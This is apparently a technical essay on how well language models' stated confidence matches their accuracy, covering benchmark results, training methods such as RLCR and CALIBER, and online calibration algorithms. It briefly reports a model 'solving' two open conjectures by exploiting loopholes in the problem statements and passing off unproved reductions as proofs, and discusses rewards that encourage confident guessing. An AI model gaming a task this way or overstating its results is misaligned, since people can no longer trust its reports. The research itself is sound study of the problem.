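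Flash-Lite's stated confidence was nearly always either near 25% or between 80% and 100%, and it bore little relation to whether the answer was right. Confidence reported by very small models can be even less informative. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (Cacioli, 2026) tested Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google, on 1,000 trivia questions. The model reported near-maximum confidence on 97.7% of them and was right on 57.2%. Its AUROC was 0.554, barely above chance, so choosing a different confidence cutoff would not have helped a user much in separating right answers from wrong ones.

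On the questions about unknowable facts, the better models were underconfident instead. Models generally stated 25%, which the prompt had described as a random guess, but the better ones were right far more often than that. Some of the wrong options may have been easier to rule out than intended.

GPT-5 gives a cleaner test of how reasoning affects calibration than LifeEval, because the same model was run at three levels of effort. Its ECE was 0.078 at low effort, 0.067 at standard and 0.076 at high, with variation between runs of 0.010 to 0.027. Its Brier score improved from 0.141 at low effort to 0.117 at standard, then worsened slightly to 0.121 at high. ffrench-Constant and colleagues conclude that reasoning effort broadly tracks calibration, but these ECEs don't show that, since the low and high results differ by less than the variation between runs.

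They also compared the models with one volunteer, who had internet access and one minute per question. The volunteer's Brier score was 0.105 and ECE was 0.053, about as good as the best models, but a single person is a weak baseline for human calibration.

### Forecasting success on open conjectures

The tests so far used questions whose answers were already known. Khaitan and colleagues studied whether a model could predict its success on unsolved mathematics problems. In August 2026 they asked GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra to list 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis, a field that uses differential equations to study shapes. They asked it to include only problems it thought it had at least a 50% chance of resolving, and to state a probability for each.

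The same model family then worked on the problems until 1 September, with web search, computation and several instances running in parallel. The researchers accepted a solution only after a separate instance had checked it, and they had the proofs formalised in Lean, a language that lets a computer verify each step. Some of the Lean proofs assume geometric facts because Lean's library doesn't yet contain them.

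The researchers removed 13 problems from the main analysis. Eight had been solved before the forecasts, and three turned out not to state a clear true-or-false question. The model had "solved" the other two only by exploiting conditions missing from the problem statements. The model solved 9 of the remaining 87.

| Stated probability | Problems | Mean forecast | Expected successes | Actual successes | Success rate |
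|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50–0.59 | 42 | 0.525 | 22.1 | 2 | 0.048 |
| 0.60–0.69 | 19 | 0.621 | 11.8 | 1 | 0.053 |
| 0.70–0.79 | 17 | 0.724 | 12.3 | 3 | 0.176 |
| 0.80–0.89 | 8 | 0.825 | 6.6 | 3 | 0.375 |
| 0.90–0.99 | 1 | 0.900 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| All | 87 | 0.617 | 53.7 | 9 | 0.103 |

The forecasts were too high in every band. They implied about 54 successes, 45 more than the model achieved, and dividing this excess by 87 gives the ECE of 0.513. Restoring the five unclear or badly worded problems and counting both loophole answers as successes lowers the ECE only to 0.495.

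According to Khaitan and colleagues, the model repeatedly treated a plausible reduction as a full proof. For instance, it reduced one conjecture with a stated probability of 0.85 to two explicit sign conditions but never proved them.

The success rate rose with the forecast, except for the single problem in the top band. The AUROC was 0.714, and the 17 problems rated at 0.75 or above included 4 of the 9 successes. But the ranking added little to the quality of the probabilities. Calculated from the bands, the Brier score's calibration term is about 0.267 and its resolution term is only 0.010. Replacing each forecast with the success rate in its band would lower the Brier score from 0.351 to about 0.083, compared with 0.093 for forecasting 10.3% on every problem.

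It is also uncertain whether the model can rank problems at all. Five of the nine successes came from two groups of closely related problems, where one idea could settle several conjectures. When the researchers allowed for such links, the 95% interval for the AUROC on the 92 problems that were open when the forecasts were made was 0.407 to 0.906, which includes 0.5, the value expected from chance.

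The model chose the problems itself and kept only those it rated at 0.5 or more. This selection cannot make a calibrated forecaster look overconfident, because events given a probability of 0.6 would still happen 60% of the time after forecasts below 0.5 were discarded. But the study has no data on forecasts below 0.5, and the problems the model picked as promising may not be typical of research mathematics.

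The request may also have inflated the forecasts, because the model had to find 100 problems that met the minimum. Nearly half of the 87 forecasts fall in the lowest band, and some of these may be lower estimates that the model raised to fill the list. This would not explain the higher bands, because a problem could be included without a forecast of 0.7 or 0.8.

It is also unclear how much work on each problem the forecasts assumed. The request mentioned one or two focused sessions, while the original list of problems mentioned several weeks, and the paper doesn't report how much effort went into each problem. With more effort the model might have solved more of them, but it would have needed about six times as many successes to match its forecasts.

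### The same models on different tests

Humanity's Last Exam is a set of 2,500 expert-level questions that a quick internet search cannot answer. Scale Labs, which publishes a leaderboard for the exam, measures calibration error as the root-mean-square gap between models' stated confidence and their accuracy. It squares the gap in each bin, averages the squares and takes the square root, so large gaps count for more than they would in a simple average.

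In results from 1 May 2026 listed in the encyclopedia article *Humanity's Last Exam*, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was the most accurate model, at 46.4%, with a calibration error of 51%. If it had stated 100% confidence in every answer, its error would have been about 54%, so its stated confidence was only slightly better calibrated than constant certainty. GPT-5.4 Pro was nearly as accurate, at 44.3%, and had a lower calibration error of 38%. Claude Opus 4.7 had an accuracy of 36.2% and a calibration error of 47%.

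Some of this apparent overconfidence may come from mistakes in the exam. An earlier version of the article describes a 2025 investigation by the research organisation FutureHouse, which suggested that around 30% of the exam's answers to text-only chemistry and biology questions could be wrong. When the answer key is wrong, a model that confidently gives the right answer is counted as overconfident.

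The root-mean-square error is not directly comparable with ECE, but it does limit what the ECE could be. Since no gap can exceed 1, the ECE computed with the same bins must lie between the square of the root-mean-square error and the error itself. An error of 50% therefore means an ECE between 0.25 and 0.50. This makes a rough comparison possible for models that appear in more than one test (the exam's figures here are from February 2026, when Claude Opus 4.6 ran in its "thinking" mode):

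| Model | LifeEval ECE | ConfidenceBench ECE | Humanity's Last Exam, possible ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.025 | 0.198 | |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.063 | 0.169 | |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | | 0.069 | 0.21–0.46 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | | 0.086 | 0.25–0.50 |

Each of these models was at least two and a half times as badly calibrated on one test as on the other. Difficulty probably explains part of this. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was right 83% of the time on ConfidenceBench but 46% on Humanity's Last Exam, and the hard-easy effect predicts more overconfidence on the harder test. Difficulty is less likely to explain Gemini 2.5 Pro's results. It was right less often on LifeEval (54%) than on ConfidenceBench (69%), but it was far better calibrated on LifeEval, where it seems to have known the life tables.

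The methods also differed, so comparing models within one test is much safer than comparing them across several. Michael and colleagues dropped unusable answers, while ffrench-Constant and colleagues counted them as random guesses at 25%. Khaitan and colleagues asked about the outcome of weeks of work, and their five bins covered only the upper half of the scale. None of these researchers asked models to forecast public events such as elections, where a model's knowledge of its own abilities matters less.

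Newer models in ConfidenceBench were often, but not always, better calibrated. The ECE of Claude Sonnet fell from 0.169 in version 4 to 0.110 in 4.5 and 0.096 in 4.6. Claude Opus rose from 0.124 in version 4.1 to 0.141 in 4.5, then fell to 0.069 in 4.6. The worst-calibrated model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, was one of Google's newest in the test. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), dated 3 September, calls Astra the most capable model the company has broadly deployed. None of these tests included Astra, and its greater capability is not enough reason to assume that its stated confidence is more reliable.

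## Can calibration be fixed before a model is released?

Calibration can largely be fixed before release for questions similar to those the developer used in training and testing. In a 2025 experiment, changing the training reward reduced a model's expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.37 to 0.03 on such questions. On other question sets, the model trained with the new reward still had an ECE of 0.21.

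### Where the overconfidence comes from

A language model first goes through pretraining, in which it learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text. Pretraining minimises log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Like the Brier score, log loss is a proper scoring rule. Suppose a model gives its favourite next token a probability of 0.8 at many points in the text, but that token comes next at only 60% of them. With all other tokens counted as one alternative, the average loss at those points is

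$$-0.6\ln 0.8-0.4\ln 0.2=0.778$$

A probability of 0.6 would have lowered the loss to 0.673. Replacing every 0.8 with 0.6 is so simple that training should make the change, so few large errors of this kind should survive. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues rely on a similar expectation in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025). They take all the texts to which a model gives more than a certain probability, and compare the model's total probability for those texts with the true total. They argue that the difference is small after pretraining.

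Calibration in this sense does not prevent false statements. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) argues that models that predict text well should produce plausible falsehoods, called hallucinations, even under ideal conditions. In an example from Kalai and colleagues, if 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. A model that has never seen someone's birthday and gives each date a probability of 1/365 is calibrated, but the date it prints will almost certainly be wrong, and the answer doesn't show how low its probability was.

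Pretraining does not calibrate verbalized confidence either. Log loss trains the model to write "90%" about as often as people do in similar passages, which has little to do with the model's own accuracy. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) asked the pretrained version of Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, for answers and its confidence in them. On the HotpotQA question set, it was right 39.7% of the time and had an ECE of 0.53.

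Later training can also reward guessing. Developers often use reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers, a program scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Suppose a right answer scores 1 and anything else, including "I don't know", scores 0. An answer with probability p of being right then has an expected score of p, so guessing is better than abstaining whether p is 0.9 or 0.01. This is the earlier abstention rule with the error penalty k set to 0, which makes the threshold k/(1 + k) equal to 0.

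Many benchmarks score a declined question the same as a wrong answer, which rewards guessing. Suppose two models each know 60 of 100 answers and have a 25% chance of guessing each of the others correctly. The model that declines the 40 uncertain questions scores 60, while the one that guesses scores about 70 and makes about 30 errors. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) lists eight widely cited benchmarks that give no credit for expressing uncertainty, including MMLU-Pro, GPQA and Humanity's Last Exam. The leaderboard for Humanity's Last Exam does publish calibration error, but separately from accuracy. According to the same paper, reinforcement learning from human feedback, where the reward comes from people's preferences, favours confident responses whether or not they are right. Kalai and colleagues want the main benchmarks to change their scoring, because they doubt that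 a few extra tests for hallucination could outweigh the incentive to guess.

A reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one also ignores the model's stated confidence, so it does nothing to keep that confidence accurate. After Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA with this reward, the model answered 63.0% of questions correctly, with an ECE of 0.37 and an AUROC of 0.50. A model with the same accuracy that claimed 100% confidence in every answer would get the same ECE and AUROC. The ECE had fallen from 0.53, but only because the model was right more often. On six other question sets, accuracy hardly changed and the ECE rose from 0.40 to 0.46.

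### Temperature scaling

The cheapest remedy adjusts the probabilities without retraining the model. A model computes a score z<sub>i</sub>, called a logit, for each option i and converts the scores to probabilities. Temperature scaling first divides every score by a constant τ. (Most papers call this constant T, which here stands for the horizon.)

$$p_i=\frac{e^{z_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/\tau}}$$

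A τ above 1 brings the probabilities closer together, and a τ below 1 moves them further apart. The developer chooses the τ that gives the lowest log loss on labelled examples kept out of training.

With only two options, such as "right" and "wrong", this amounts to dividing the log odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), by τ. For the company whose system stated 0.95 for 1,000 answers and got 80% of them right, the log odds are 2.94 for 0.95 and 1.39 for 0.8, so the best τ is 2.94/1.39, or about 2.12. The corrected value of 0.8 is below the company's cutoff, so the company would now review these answers, which costs half as much as skipping the checks. The same τ changes 0.99 to 0.90 and 0.70 to 0.60, and leaves 0.50 unchanged.

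A single temperature τ cannot correct every kind of error. With two options, no τ can move a confidence from above 0.5 to below it. The seven weaker models that Michael and colleagues tested on logic puzzles would have needed that correction, because their average confidence was above 50% and their accuracy was below it. Different tasks can also need opposite corrections. If every answer in a set had that set's average confidence, Michael and colleagues' reading-comprehension set would need a τ of about 0.54 and their logic puzzles about 4.8. With two options, temperature scaling also does not change the AUROC.

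Isotonic regression is more flexible. It fits a step function that never decreases, so it can adjust neighbouring confidence values by different amounts. In *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs*, Zollo, Wang and Zemel (2026) fit this function without knowing which answers are right, by drawing two answers to each question and recording whether the answers agree. Over 36 combinations of model and question set, this reduced the average ECE of token probabilities from 0.197 to 0.069, compared with 0.051 for a version that used correctness labels. The AUROC stayed at about 0.65.

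### Rewarding honest confidence

A developer can instead change the reward. Damani and colleagues' method, reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), has the model write a confidence q after its answer and subtracts a Brier penalty from the reward for correctness. With y equal to 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

$$R=y-(q-y)^2$$

If the answer has probability p of being right, the expected penalty is (p − q)² + p(1 − p), as for any Brier score, so the expected reward is

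$$\mathbb{E}[R]=p-(p-q)^2-p(1-p)=p^2-(p-q)^2$$

If an answer has probability p of being right, the average score is highest when the stated confidence q equals p, and that score is p². Since p² increases with p, the best answer to give is the one most likely to be right. At p = 0.7, stating 70% confidence scores 0.49 on average, while claiming certainty scores 0.40.

The second property matters because a model could otherwise stay calibrated by deliberately giving a wrong answer and stating a confidence of 0. Under RLCR, that earns a reward of 0, which is less than the expected reward for any honest attempt. If log loss (with natural logarithms) replaced the Brier penalty, the deliberately wrong answer would have the higher expected reward whenever the honest answer had less than about a 65% chance of being right. At 30%, for example, the honest answer's expected reward would be 0.30 − 0.61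 = −0.31. Damani and colleagues show that other bounded proper scoring rules can replace the Brier penalty.

RLCR does not stop a model from guessing. A guess with a 10% chance of being correct still receives an average reward of 0.01, but only if the model states its confidence as 10%.

To test the method, Damani and colleagues again trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions. Each question needs facts from two paragraphs, and the researchers removed one or both paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions, so the model often had to answer with evidence missing. The last three columns show averages over six question sets not used in training.

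| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA ECE | HotpotQA AUROC | Other sets, accuracy | Other sets, ECE | Other sets, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining only | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Reward for correctness | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| The same, plus a second model that rates the answers | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

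RLCR made the model much better calibrated with almost no loss of accuracy. On HotpotQA, the Brier score fell from 0.37 to 0.21. Stating 62.1% confidence for every answer would have scored 0.235, so most of the improvement came from calibration and only a little from telling right answers from wrong ones. In a separate run on mathematics problems, the ECE was 0.10 with RLCR and 0.26 with the ordinary reward.

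Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) report weaknesses in RLCR in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*. When they applied it to Qwen3-8B, a finished reasoning model, the ECE fell but the AUROC did not improve. Accuracy was 39.1% lower on a set of harder mathematics problems than on an easier set, but mean confidence was only 9.7% lower. The model still showed the hard-easy effect, even though its training directly penalised it.

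Wang and colleagues blame the confidence values the model used before this training. Qwen3-8B and two other models stated a confidence below 0.5 in fewer than 5% of their responses. Reinforcement learning can only reinforce values that the model tries. If a model states the same value 99% of the time and rewards differ by at most 1, the combined training signal on all its confidence values is at most 0.02.

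Wang and colleagues address this with a round of ordinary fine-tuning beforehand, on examples that cover the whole confidence scale. Each example's target confidence is the average of the model's success rate on the question over 50 attempts and the result of that attempt, counted as 1 if right and 0 if wrong. If the model solves a question 60% of the time, its right attempts get a target of 0.8 and its wrong ones 0.3. They report that this improved both calibration and ranking for all five training methods they tried.

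### Confidence before and after reasoning

Before it starts on a question, a reasoning model can estimate the chance that an attempt will succeed. Once it has an answer, it can estimate the chance that this particular answer is right. Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026), in *CALIBER*, train a model to report both estimates, with a separate Brier reward for each.

During training, the model attempts each question several times. If 6 of 8 attempts are right, the target for the first report is 0.75 on all eight attempts. The target for the second report is 1 on the six right attempts and 0 on the two wrong ones. The first report would suit routing because the model gives it before it starts working on the question.

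Finlay and colleagues trained two models, with 7 billion and 30 billion parameters, on mathematics problems. For the smaller model, CALIBER's second report had an ECE of 0.028 on new problems of the same kind, compared with 0.092 for their version of RLCR and 0.211 for a reward based only on correctness. Its accuracy was 78.0%, about one percentage point below the model trained only for correctness. For the larger model, CALIBER's ECE was 0.022, close to RLCR's 0.029. These results may make all the methods look slightly better than they are, because the researchers used the same 1,000 problems to choose which stage of training to report.

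Giving each report its own target may not explain the gain on familiar problems. When Finlay and colleagues swapped the two targets, the smaller model's ECE was 0.024, slightly lower than with the proper assignment. But on all three sets of other kinds of questions, the swapped version had a higher ECE for both model sizes, which is stronger evidence for their explanation.

### What training changes inside a model

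A model could become better calibrated by learning when it is wrong, or by learning some other signal that usually goes with being right. Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, tried to tell these apart. They trained ten small open models to predict, before answering a multiple-choice question, how much probability they would give the correct option. The prediction came from a probe, a simple formula applied to the model's internal activations, and the researchers adjusted the model along with it. On topics left out of training, the correlation between predicted and actual accuracy was 0.73. The numbers the models wrote out before training had a correlation of only 0.04. (Some of this difference may come from the switch from written numbers to a probe.)

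Yax and colleagues then compared the predictions with the consistency of the model's answers, meaning how strongly its probability is concentrated on a few options. For M options whose probabilities have entropy H, consistency is 1 − H/ln M. It is 0 when all options are equally likely and 1 when the model always picks the same one. A model that gives 97% to one wrong option out of four, and 1% to each of the others, has an accuracy of 0.01 and a consistency of 0.88.

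Across 38,581 test questions, trained confidence moved closer to consistency and further from accuracy as the questions became less similar to the training data. For Qwen3.5-9B on new medical topics, confidence had a correlation of 0.94 with consistency and 0.81 with accuracy. On arithmetic, where the new questions were very similar to the training questions, the correlation was 0.84 with consistency and 0.99 with accuracy. When models trained on arithmetic were tested on science or medicine, their confidence followed consistency instead.

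Training of this kind may not teach a model to detect errors it makes consistently. On the medical questions, Qwen3.5-9B's trained confidence was far too high for many questions it reliably got wrong, and it never fell below 25%, the accuracy of random guessing. Yax and colleagues suggest that such errors may be impossible to detect from inside the model, because a false belief can be as firmly established in a model as a true one. They tested only small models that answered without reasoning, and a model that checks its work step by step might catch more of these errors.

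In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, Miao and Ungar (2026) conclude that the pretrained Qwen2.5-7B has information about its accuracy but does not use it when it writes a confidence. The model's activations along one direction had a correlation of 0.80 with how often it answered a question correctly over 50 attempts. Its activations along another direction predicted the confidence it wrote. The two directions were nearly at right angles (the cosine of the angle between them was below 0.04).

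The directions aligned less well when the model solved a problem and rated its confidence in the same response. With another method of finding the directions, the cosine reached 0.26 when the model only rated its confidence, but fell as low as −0.63 when it also solved the problem. To correct this, Miao and Ungar read the accuracy signal in one run, then shift the activations in another so that the model's stated confidence matches it. They report that this improves calibration by a factor of four to seven.

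The two studies are compatible. Models mostly answer consistently when they are right, so the accuracy signal that Miao and Ungar found may partly reflect consistency. If so, eliciting it would help on most questions but not on those a model consistently gets wrong.

### What a held-out test guarantees

Before release, a developer can test any of these remedies on labelled cases that were not used in training or in fitting the correction. If the test cases and future cases are independent draws from the same distribution, whatever that distribution is, the test supports a guarantee about future cases. Suppose 1,000 test answers have a stated probability of 0.8 and 80% of them are right. By Hoeffding's inequality, the developer can then be 95% confident that the long-run success rate for answers with that stated probability is within 0.043 of 0.8.

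The isotonic correction of Zollo and colleagues comes with a guarantee of this type. With n held-out cases, the calibration error that remains is at most on the order of

$$n^{-1/6}\sqrt{\ln n}$$

This bound shrinks very slowly as cases are added. Halving it takes 64 times as many cases, ignoring the logarithm. At n = 400, the most Zollo and colleagues used, the expression is about 0.90, and they acknowledge that the bound is not tight at such sizes. The bound also concerns how often another answer would agree, so a guarantee about correctness requires assuming that agreement tracks correctness. They note that even the guarantee about agreement fails if the held-out cases differ from those in use.

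### When the cases or the settings change

All the models in this table learned from mathematics problems. Finlay and colleagues' results on other kinds of questions show how much calibration can be lost. GPQA contains difficult science questions, and TriviaQA and SimpleQA contain factual ones.

| Model and reward | ECE, mathematics | ECE, GPQA | ECE, TriviaQA | ECE, SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
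| 7B, correctness only | 0.211 | 0.609 | 0.317 | 0.789 |
| 7B, RLCR | 0.092 | 0.149 | 0.161 | 0.546 |
| 7B, CALIBER | 0.028 | 0.093 | 0.082 | 0.296 |
| 30B, CALIBER | 0.022 | 0.025 | 0.111 | 0.399 |

A developer who measured a calibration error of 0.028 on mathematics would not have known that it was 0.296 on SimpleQA, where the model was right only 5% of the time. Good calibration can carry over to other subjects, since the larger model was almost as well calibrated on GPQA as on mathematics. CALIBER also gave far better calibration than the ordinary reward on every test set, so training for calibration seems worthwhile even when the model will face questions unlike those it was tested on.

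Recalibration can make calibration worse when the correction is fitted on one dataset and used on another. In Zollo and colleagues' tests on two mathematics sets, the original token probabilities had an average ECE of 0.101. Correcting them lowered the ECE to 0.045 when the correction was fitted on the same set, but raised it to 0.140 when it was fitted on the other set. On three sets of factual and science questions, correction lowered the ECE from 0.290 to 0.094 when fitted on the same set, and to 0.180 when fitted on a different one.

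Changing the language weakened the correction less. Zollo and colleagues fitted it on mathematics problems in some languages and tested it on others, for example by separating Romance languages from the rest. The ECE was 0.081, compared with 0.135 without the correction. The closest figure for matched fitting and test data is the 0.045 above, but that average also includes a second, English-only dataset.

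Calibration can also fail when the questions stay the same and only the model's settings change. In *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026) studied conformal prediction, in which a system gives a set of possible answers instead of one. A threshold fitted on held-out cases determines which answers enter the set, and they aimed for the set to contain the right answer 90% of the time. They varied the temperature and the quantization, which stores a model's numbers with fewer bits to save memory.

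For eight small models running in a 4-bit format at a temperature of 0.5, the sets contained the right answer an average of 90.2% of the time on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test, when the threshold was fitted under those same settings. With thresholds fitted under the other eleven combinations of settings, the average was 63.9%, and under the worst combination it was 50.8%. The drop was smaller on the other three tests, and for some models the sets contained the right answer more often than intended.

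For example, suppose the right answer has a probability of 0.2 and a wrong one has 0.8 at a temperature of 1, and the set includes every answer with a probability above 0.1. Under the temperature formula, lowering the temperature to 0.5 squares the odds against the right answer from 4:1 to 16:1, so its probability falls to 0.06 and it drops out of the set. For the same reason, a τ fitted for temperature scaling becomes wrong if someone later changes the temperature the system uses to compute its probabilities.

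Doula and Mühlhäuser protect against such changes by fitting a threshold for each combination of settings and using the most cautious one. This restored the intended 90% in nearly all cases but made the sets larger. The method requires a list of the possible settings and labelled cases for each, and a developer cannot list every question, language or user that a model will be used with after release. A guarantee that covers unlisted changes would have to hold without assuming that future cases resemble past ones.

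## Can a forecaster stay calibrated whatever happens next?

A forecaster can stay calibrated whatever happens next if it may choose its forecasts partly at random and the outcomes cannot depend on how the random draws turn out. Foster and Vohra proved this in *Asymptotic Calibration* (1998) without assuming anything about where the outcomes come from. According to *Calibrated Forecasts* (Hart, 2022), journals repeatedly rejected the paper on the grounds that the result "cannot be true", and it appeared seven years after the technical report.

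In this setting, the forecaster learns each outcome before it makes the next forecast, unlike in a test before release. It needs this feedback because different periods may call for different corrections, as Foster and Hart point out in *Forecast-Hedging and Calibration* (2021).

### The game

Foster and Vohra describe forecasting as a game against Nature, which later papers call the adversary. It lasts T rounds, and each round t has four steps:

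1. The forecaster looks at all earlier forecasts and outcomes and chooses a probability for each forecast it might make. It might decide to state 0.6 with probability 0.4 and 0.7 with probability 0.6.
2. The adversary chooses the outcome y<sub>t</sub>, which is 1 or 0. It knows the history and the forecaster's algorithm, so it can work out the probabilities from step 1, but it does not know which forecast will come up.
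3. The forecaster draws its forecast p<sub>t</sub>.
4. Both players see p<sub>t</sub> and y<sub>t</sub>, and the next round begins.

The order of steps 2 and 3 doesn't matter as long as neither player sees the other's move. In *Stronger Calibration Lower Bounds via Sidestepping* (Qiao and Valiant, 2020), the two move simultaneously. The adversary may randomize too.

The score is the cumulative calibration error K(T), which the forecaster tries to keep low and the adversary tries to raise. The adversary is a worst-case assumption, so a bound that holds against it also holds for ordinary weather, a changing population of users, and outcomes that earlier forecasts have influenced.

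The error K(T) can never exceed T, and a forecaster who says 0.5 every time keeps it to at most T/2. A forecaster succeeds if K(T) grows more slowly than T, because the average error K(T)/T then goes to zero.

### Why a deterministic forecaster fails

A deterministic forecaster always makes the same forecast after the same history, so the adversary can run the algorithm to compute p<sub>t</sub> before choosing y<sub>t</sub>. It then picks 1 if the forecast is below one half and 0 otherwise.

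Suppose the forecaster uses the value p on n<sub>p</sub> occasions. If p is below one half, the event happens every time, and the gap between expected and observed successes is n<sub>p</sub>(1 − p). If p is one half or more, the event never happens, and the gap is n<sub>p</sub>p. Each gap is at least n<sub>p</sub>/2, so

$$K(T)=\sum_{p<1/2}n_p(1-p)+\sum_{p\ge 1/2}n_p\,p\;\ge\;\frac{T}{2}$$

The average error is at least 0.5, so no deterministic algorithm has a better worst-case guarantee than forecasting 0.5 every time. Gupta and Ramdas (2022), in *Faster online calibration without randomization*, credit this argument to 1985 papers by Oakes and Dawid.

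Once the adversary knows the algorithm, it can write down the whole sequence of outcomes before the game starts. It works out the first forecast, chooses the outcome that defeats it, works out the forecast that follows, and so on to the end.

### What a hidden draw changes

Suppose the forecaster tosses a fair coin each round to choose between 0.49 and 0.51. The same attack would require the event to happen after 0.49 and not after 0.51. But the adversary has to choose the outcome without knowing the result of the toss, so that outcome is equally likely to follow either forecast. After 10,000 rounds, the observed frequencies for the two forecasts will usually be within about 0.02 of each other.

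Besides tossing the coin, the forecaster has to move to higher values as successes accumulate. If it stayed at the same two values and the adversary always chose 1, the frequency would be 1 at both values, and both forecasts would be wrong by about a half.

The draw must stay hidden until the adversary has chosen. If the adversary sees it first, the proof above applies and K(T) is again at least T/2. The same is true if the forecaster uses a pseudorandom number generator and the adversary knows its seed.

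However, the forecaster does not have to hide much from the adversary. The algorithm in *A Proof of Calibration Via Blackwell's Approachability Theorem* (Foster, 1999) randomizes only between two neighbouring values on a grid. With a grid of tenths, the adversary may know that the next forecast will be 0.6 or 0.7, without knowing which, and the forecaster can still stay close to calibrated.

### The grid algorithm

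Foster and Hart's simplified version needs only a table of running totals. The forecaster chooses each forecast from a grid such as 0, 0.1, 0.2, ..., 1. For each grid point it keeps a residual, the number of successes observed when it made that forecast minus the number expected. K(T) is the sum of the absolute values of the residuals.

If some grid point has a residual of zero, the forecaster states that point as its forecast. Unused points count as having a residual of zero, so the forecaster begins by trying each point once.

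Otherwise it looks for two neighbouring points where the residual is positive at the lower and negative at the higher. Such a pair always exists. The residual at 0 cannot be negative, because there cannot be fewer than zero successes, and the residual at 1 cannot be positive, because successes cannot outnumber forecasts. The sign must therefore change from positive to negative somewhere between them.

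The forecaster then picks one of the two points at random, with probabilities that make the weighted residuals cancel. Suppose the residual is +3 at 0.6 and −2 at 0.7. If w is the probability of stating 0.6, the residuals cancel when 3w = 2(1 − w), so w = 0.4. The forecaster therefore states 0.6 with probability 0.4 and 0.7 with probability 0.6.

Events forecast at 0.6 have happened too often, so the error would shrink if the next one did not happen. Events forecast at 0.7 have happened too rarely, so the error would shrink if the next one did. The adversary has to choose one outcome for both forecasts. The sum of the two squared residuals was 9 + 4 = 13 before the round, and the table shows the sum after it.

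| Outcome | If the forecast was 0.6 | If the forecast was 0.7 | Average over the draw |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.56 | 11.89 | 13.36 |
| 0 | 9.76 | 16.29 | 13.68 |

For example, a success at 0.6 raises that residual from 3 to 3.4, which makes the sum of squares 3.4² + 4 = 15.56. If the adversary could see the draw, it would choose 1 after 0.6 and 0 after 0.7, raising the sum to 16.00 on average. Without seeing the draw, it can raise the average to at most 13.68.

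If the signs are reversed, with too few successes at 0.6 and too many at 0.7, the forecaster can do even better. Qiao and Valiant show that when both residuals are at least 1 in size, using a fair coin to choose between the two forecasts lowers the expected total error by half the distance between them. Here that would be 0.05, whichever outcome the adversary picks.

The algorithm offsets errors already made, a method Foster and Hart call "backcasting". It does not depend on what the event is or how likely it seems.

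### From squared residuals to T<sup>2/3</sup>

Part of the increase in the table comes from the gap between 0.6 and 0.7. The weighted residuals are 1.2 and −1.2, but because the forecasts are 0.1 apart, their effects on the sum do not quite cancel, leaving 2 × 1.2 × 0.1 = 0.24 for either outcome. This leftover grows with the residuals and weakens the guarantee. Foster and Hart find that with m grid points, the long-run average error is then of order 1/√m, although the grid spacing is only about 1/m.

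Measuring both residuals from the same point removes the leftover. Gupta and Ramdas divide the range from 0 to 1 into m equal cells, and the forecaster may state only the midpoints. They treat a forecast as good enough if the frequency of success at its midpoint lies inside the cell. If the frequency lies above the cell, the excess is the number of successes beyond what the upper edge would imply. If it lies below, the deficit is the number of successes missing relative to the lower edge.

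Write R<sub>i</sub> for the excess or deficit of cell i, with R<sub>i</sub> = 0 when the frequency is inside the cell. A midpoint is 1/(2m) from the edges of its cell, so each forecast adds at most that much to the error on top of the excesses and deficits:

$$K(T)\le\frac{T}{2m}+\sum_{i=1}^{m}R_i$$

The algorithm works as before. If some cell has R<sub>i</sub> = 0, the forecaster states its midpoint. Otherwise, it finds two adjacent cells where the lower, i, is in excess and the upper, i + 1, is in deficit. Such a pair exists because the lowest cell can never be in deficit and the highest can never be in excess. The two cells share an edge, e. The forecaster states the lower midpoint with probability w = R<sub>i+1</sub>/(R<sub>i</sub> + R<sub>i+1</sub>) and the upper one otherwise.

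Now let Φ be the sum of the squares of all the R<sub>i</sub>. If the forecaster states the lower midpoint and the outcome is y, the excess R<sub>i</sub> changes by y − e. If it states the upper one, the deficit R<sub>i+1</sub> changes by −(y − e). Averaged over the draw, Φ therefore rises by at most

$$2(y-e)\underbrace{\bigl[wR_i-(1-w)R_{i+1}\bigr]}_{=\,0}+(y-e)^2\;\le\;1$$

The forecaster chose w so that the bracket is zero for both outcomes. (A large step can carry a cell from excess into deficit, but the new deficit is smaller than the formula allows for.) In rounds where the forecaster states the midpoint of a cell with R<sub>i</sub> = 0, that R<sub>i</sub> rises to at most 1, so Φ again rises by at most 1. After T rounds, the expected value of Φ is at most T.

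By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, m numbers whose squares add up to Φ have a sum of at most √(mΦ). The expected sum of the R<sub>i</sub> is therefore at most √(mT), and

$$\mathbb{E}[K(T)]\le\frac{T}{2m}+\sqrt{mT}$$

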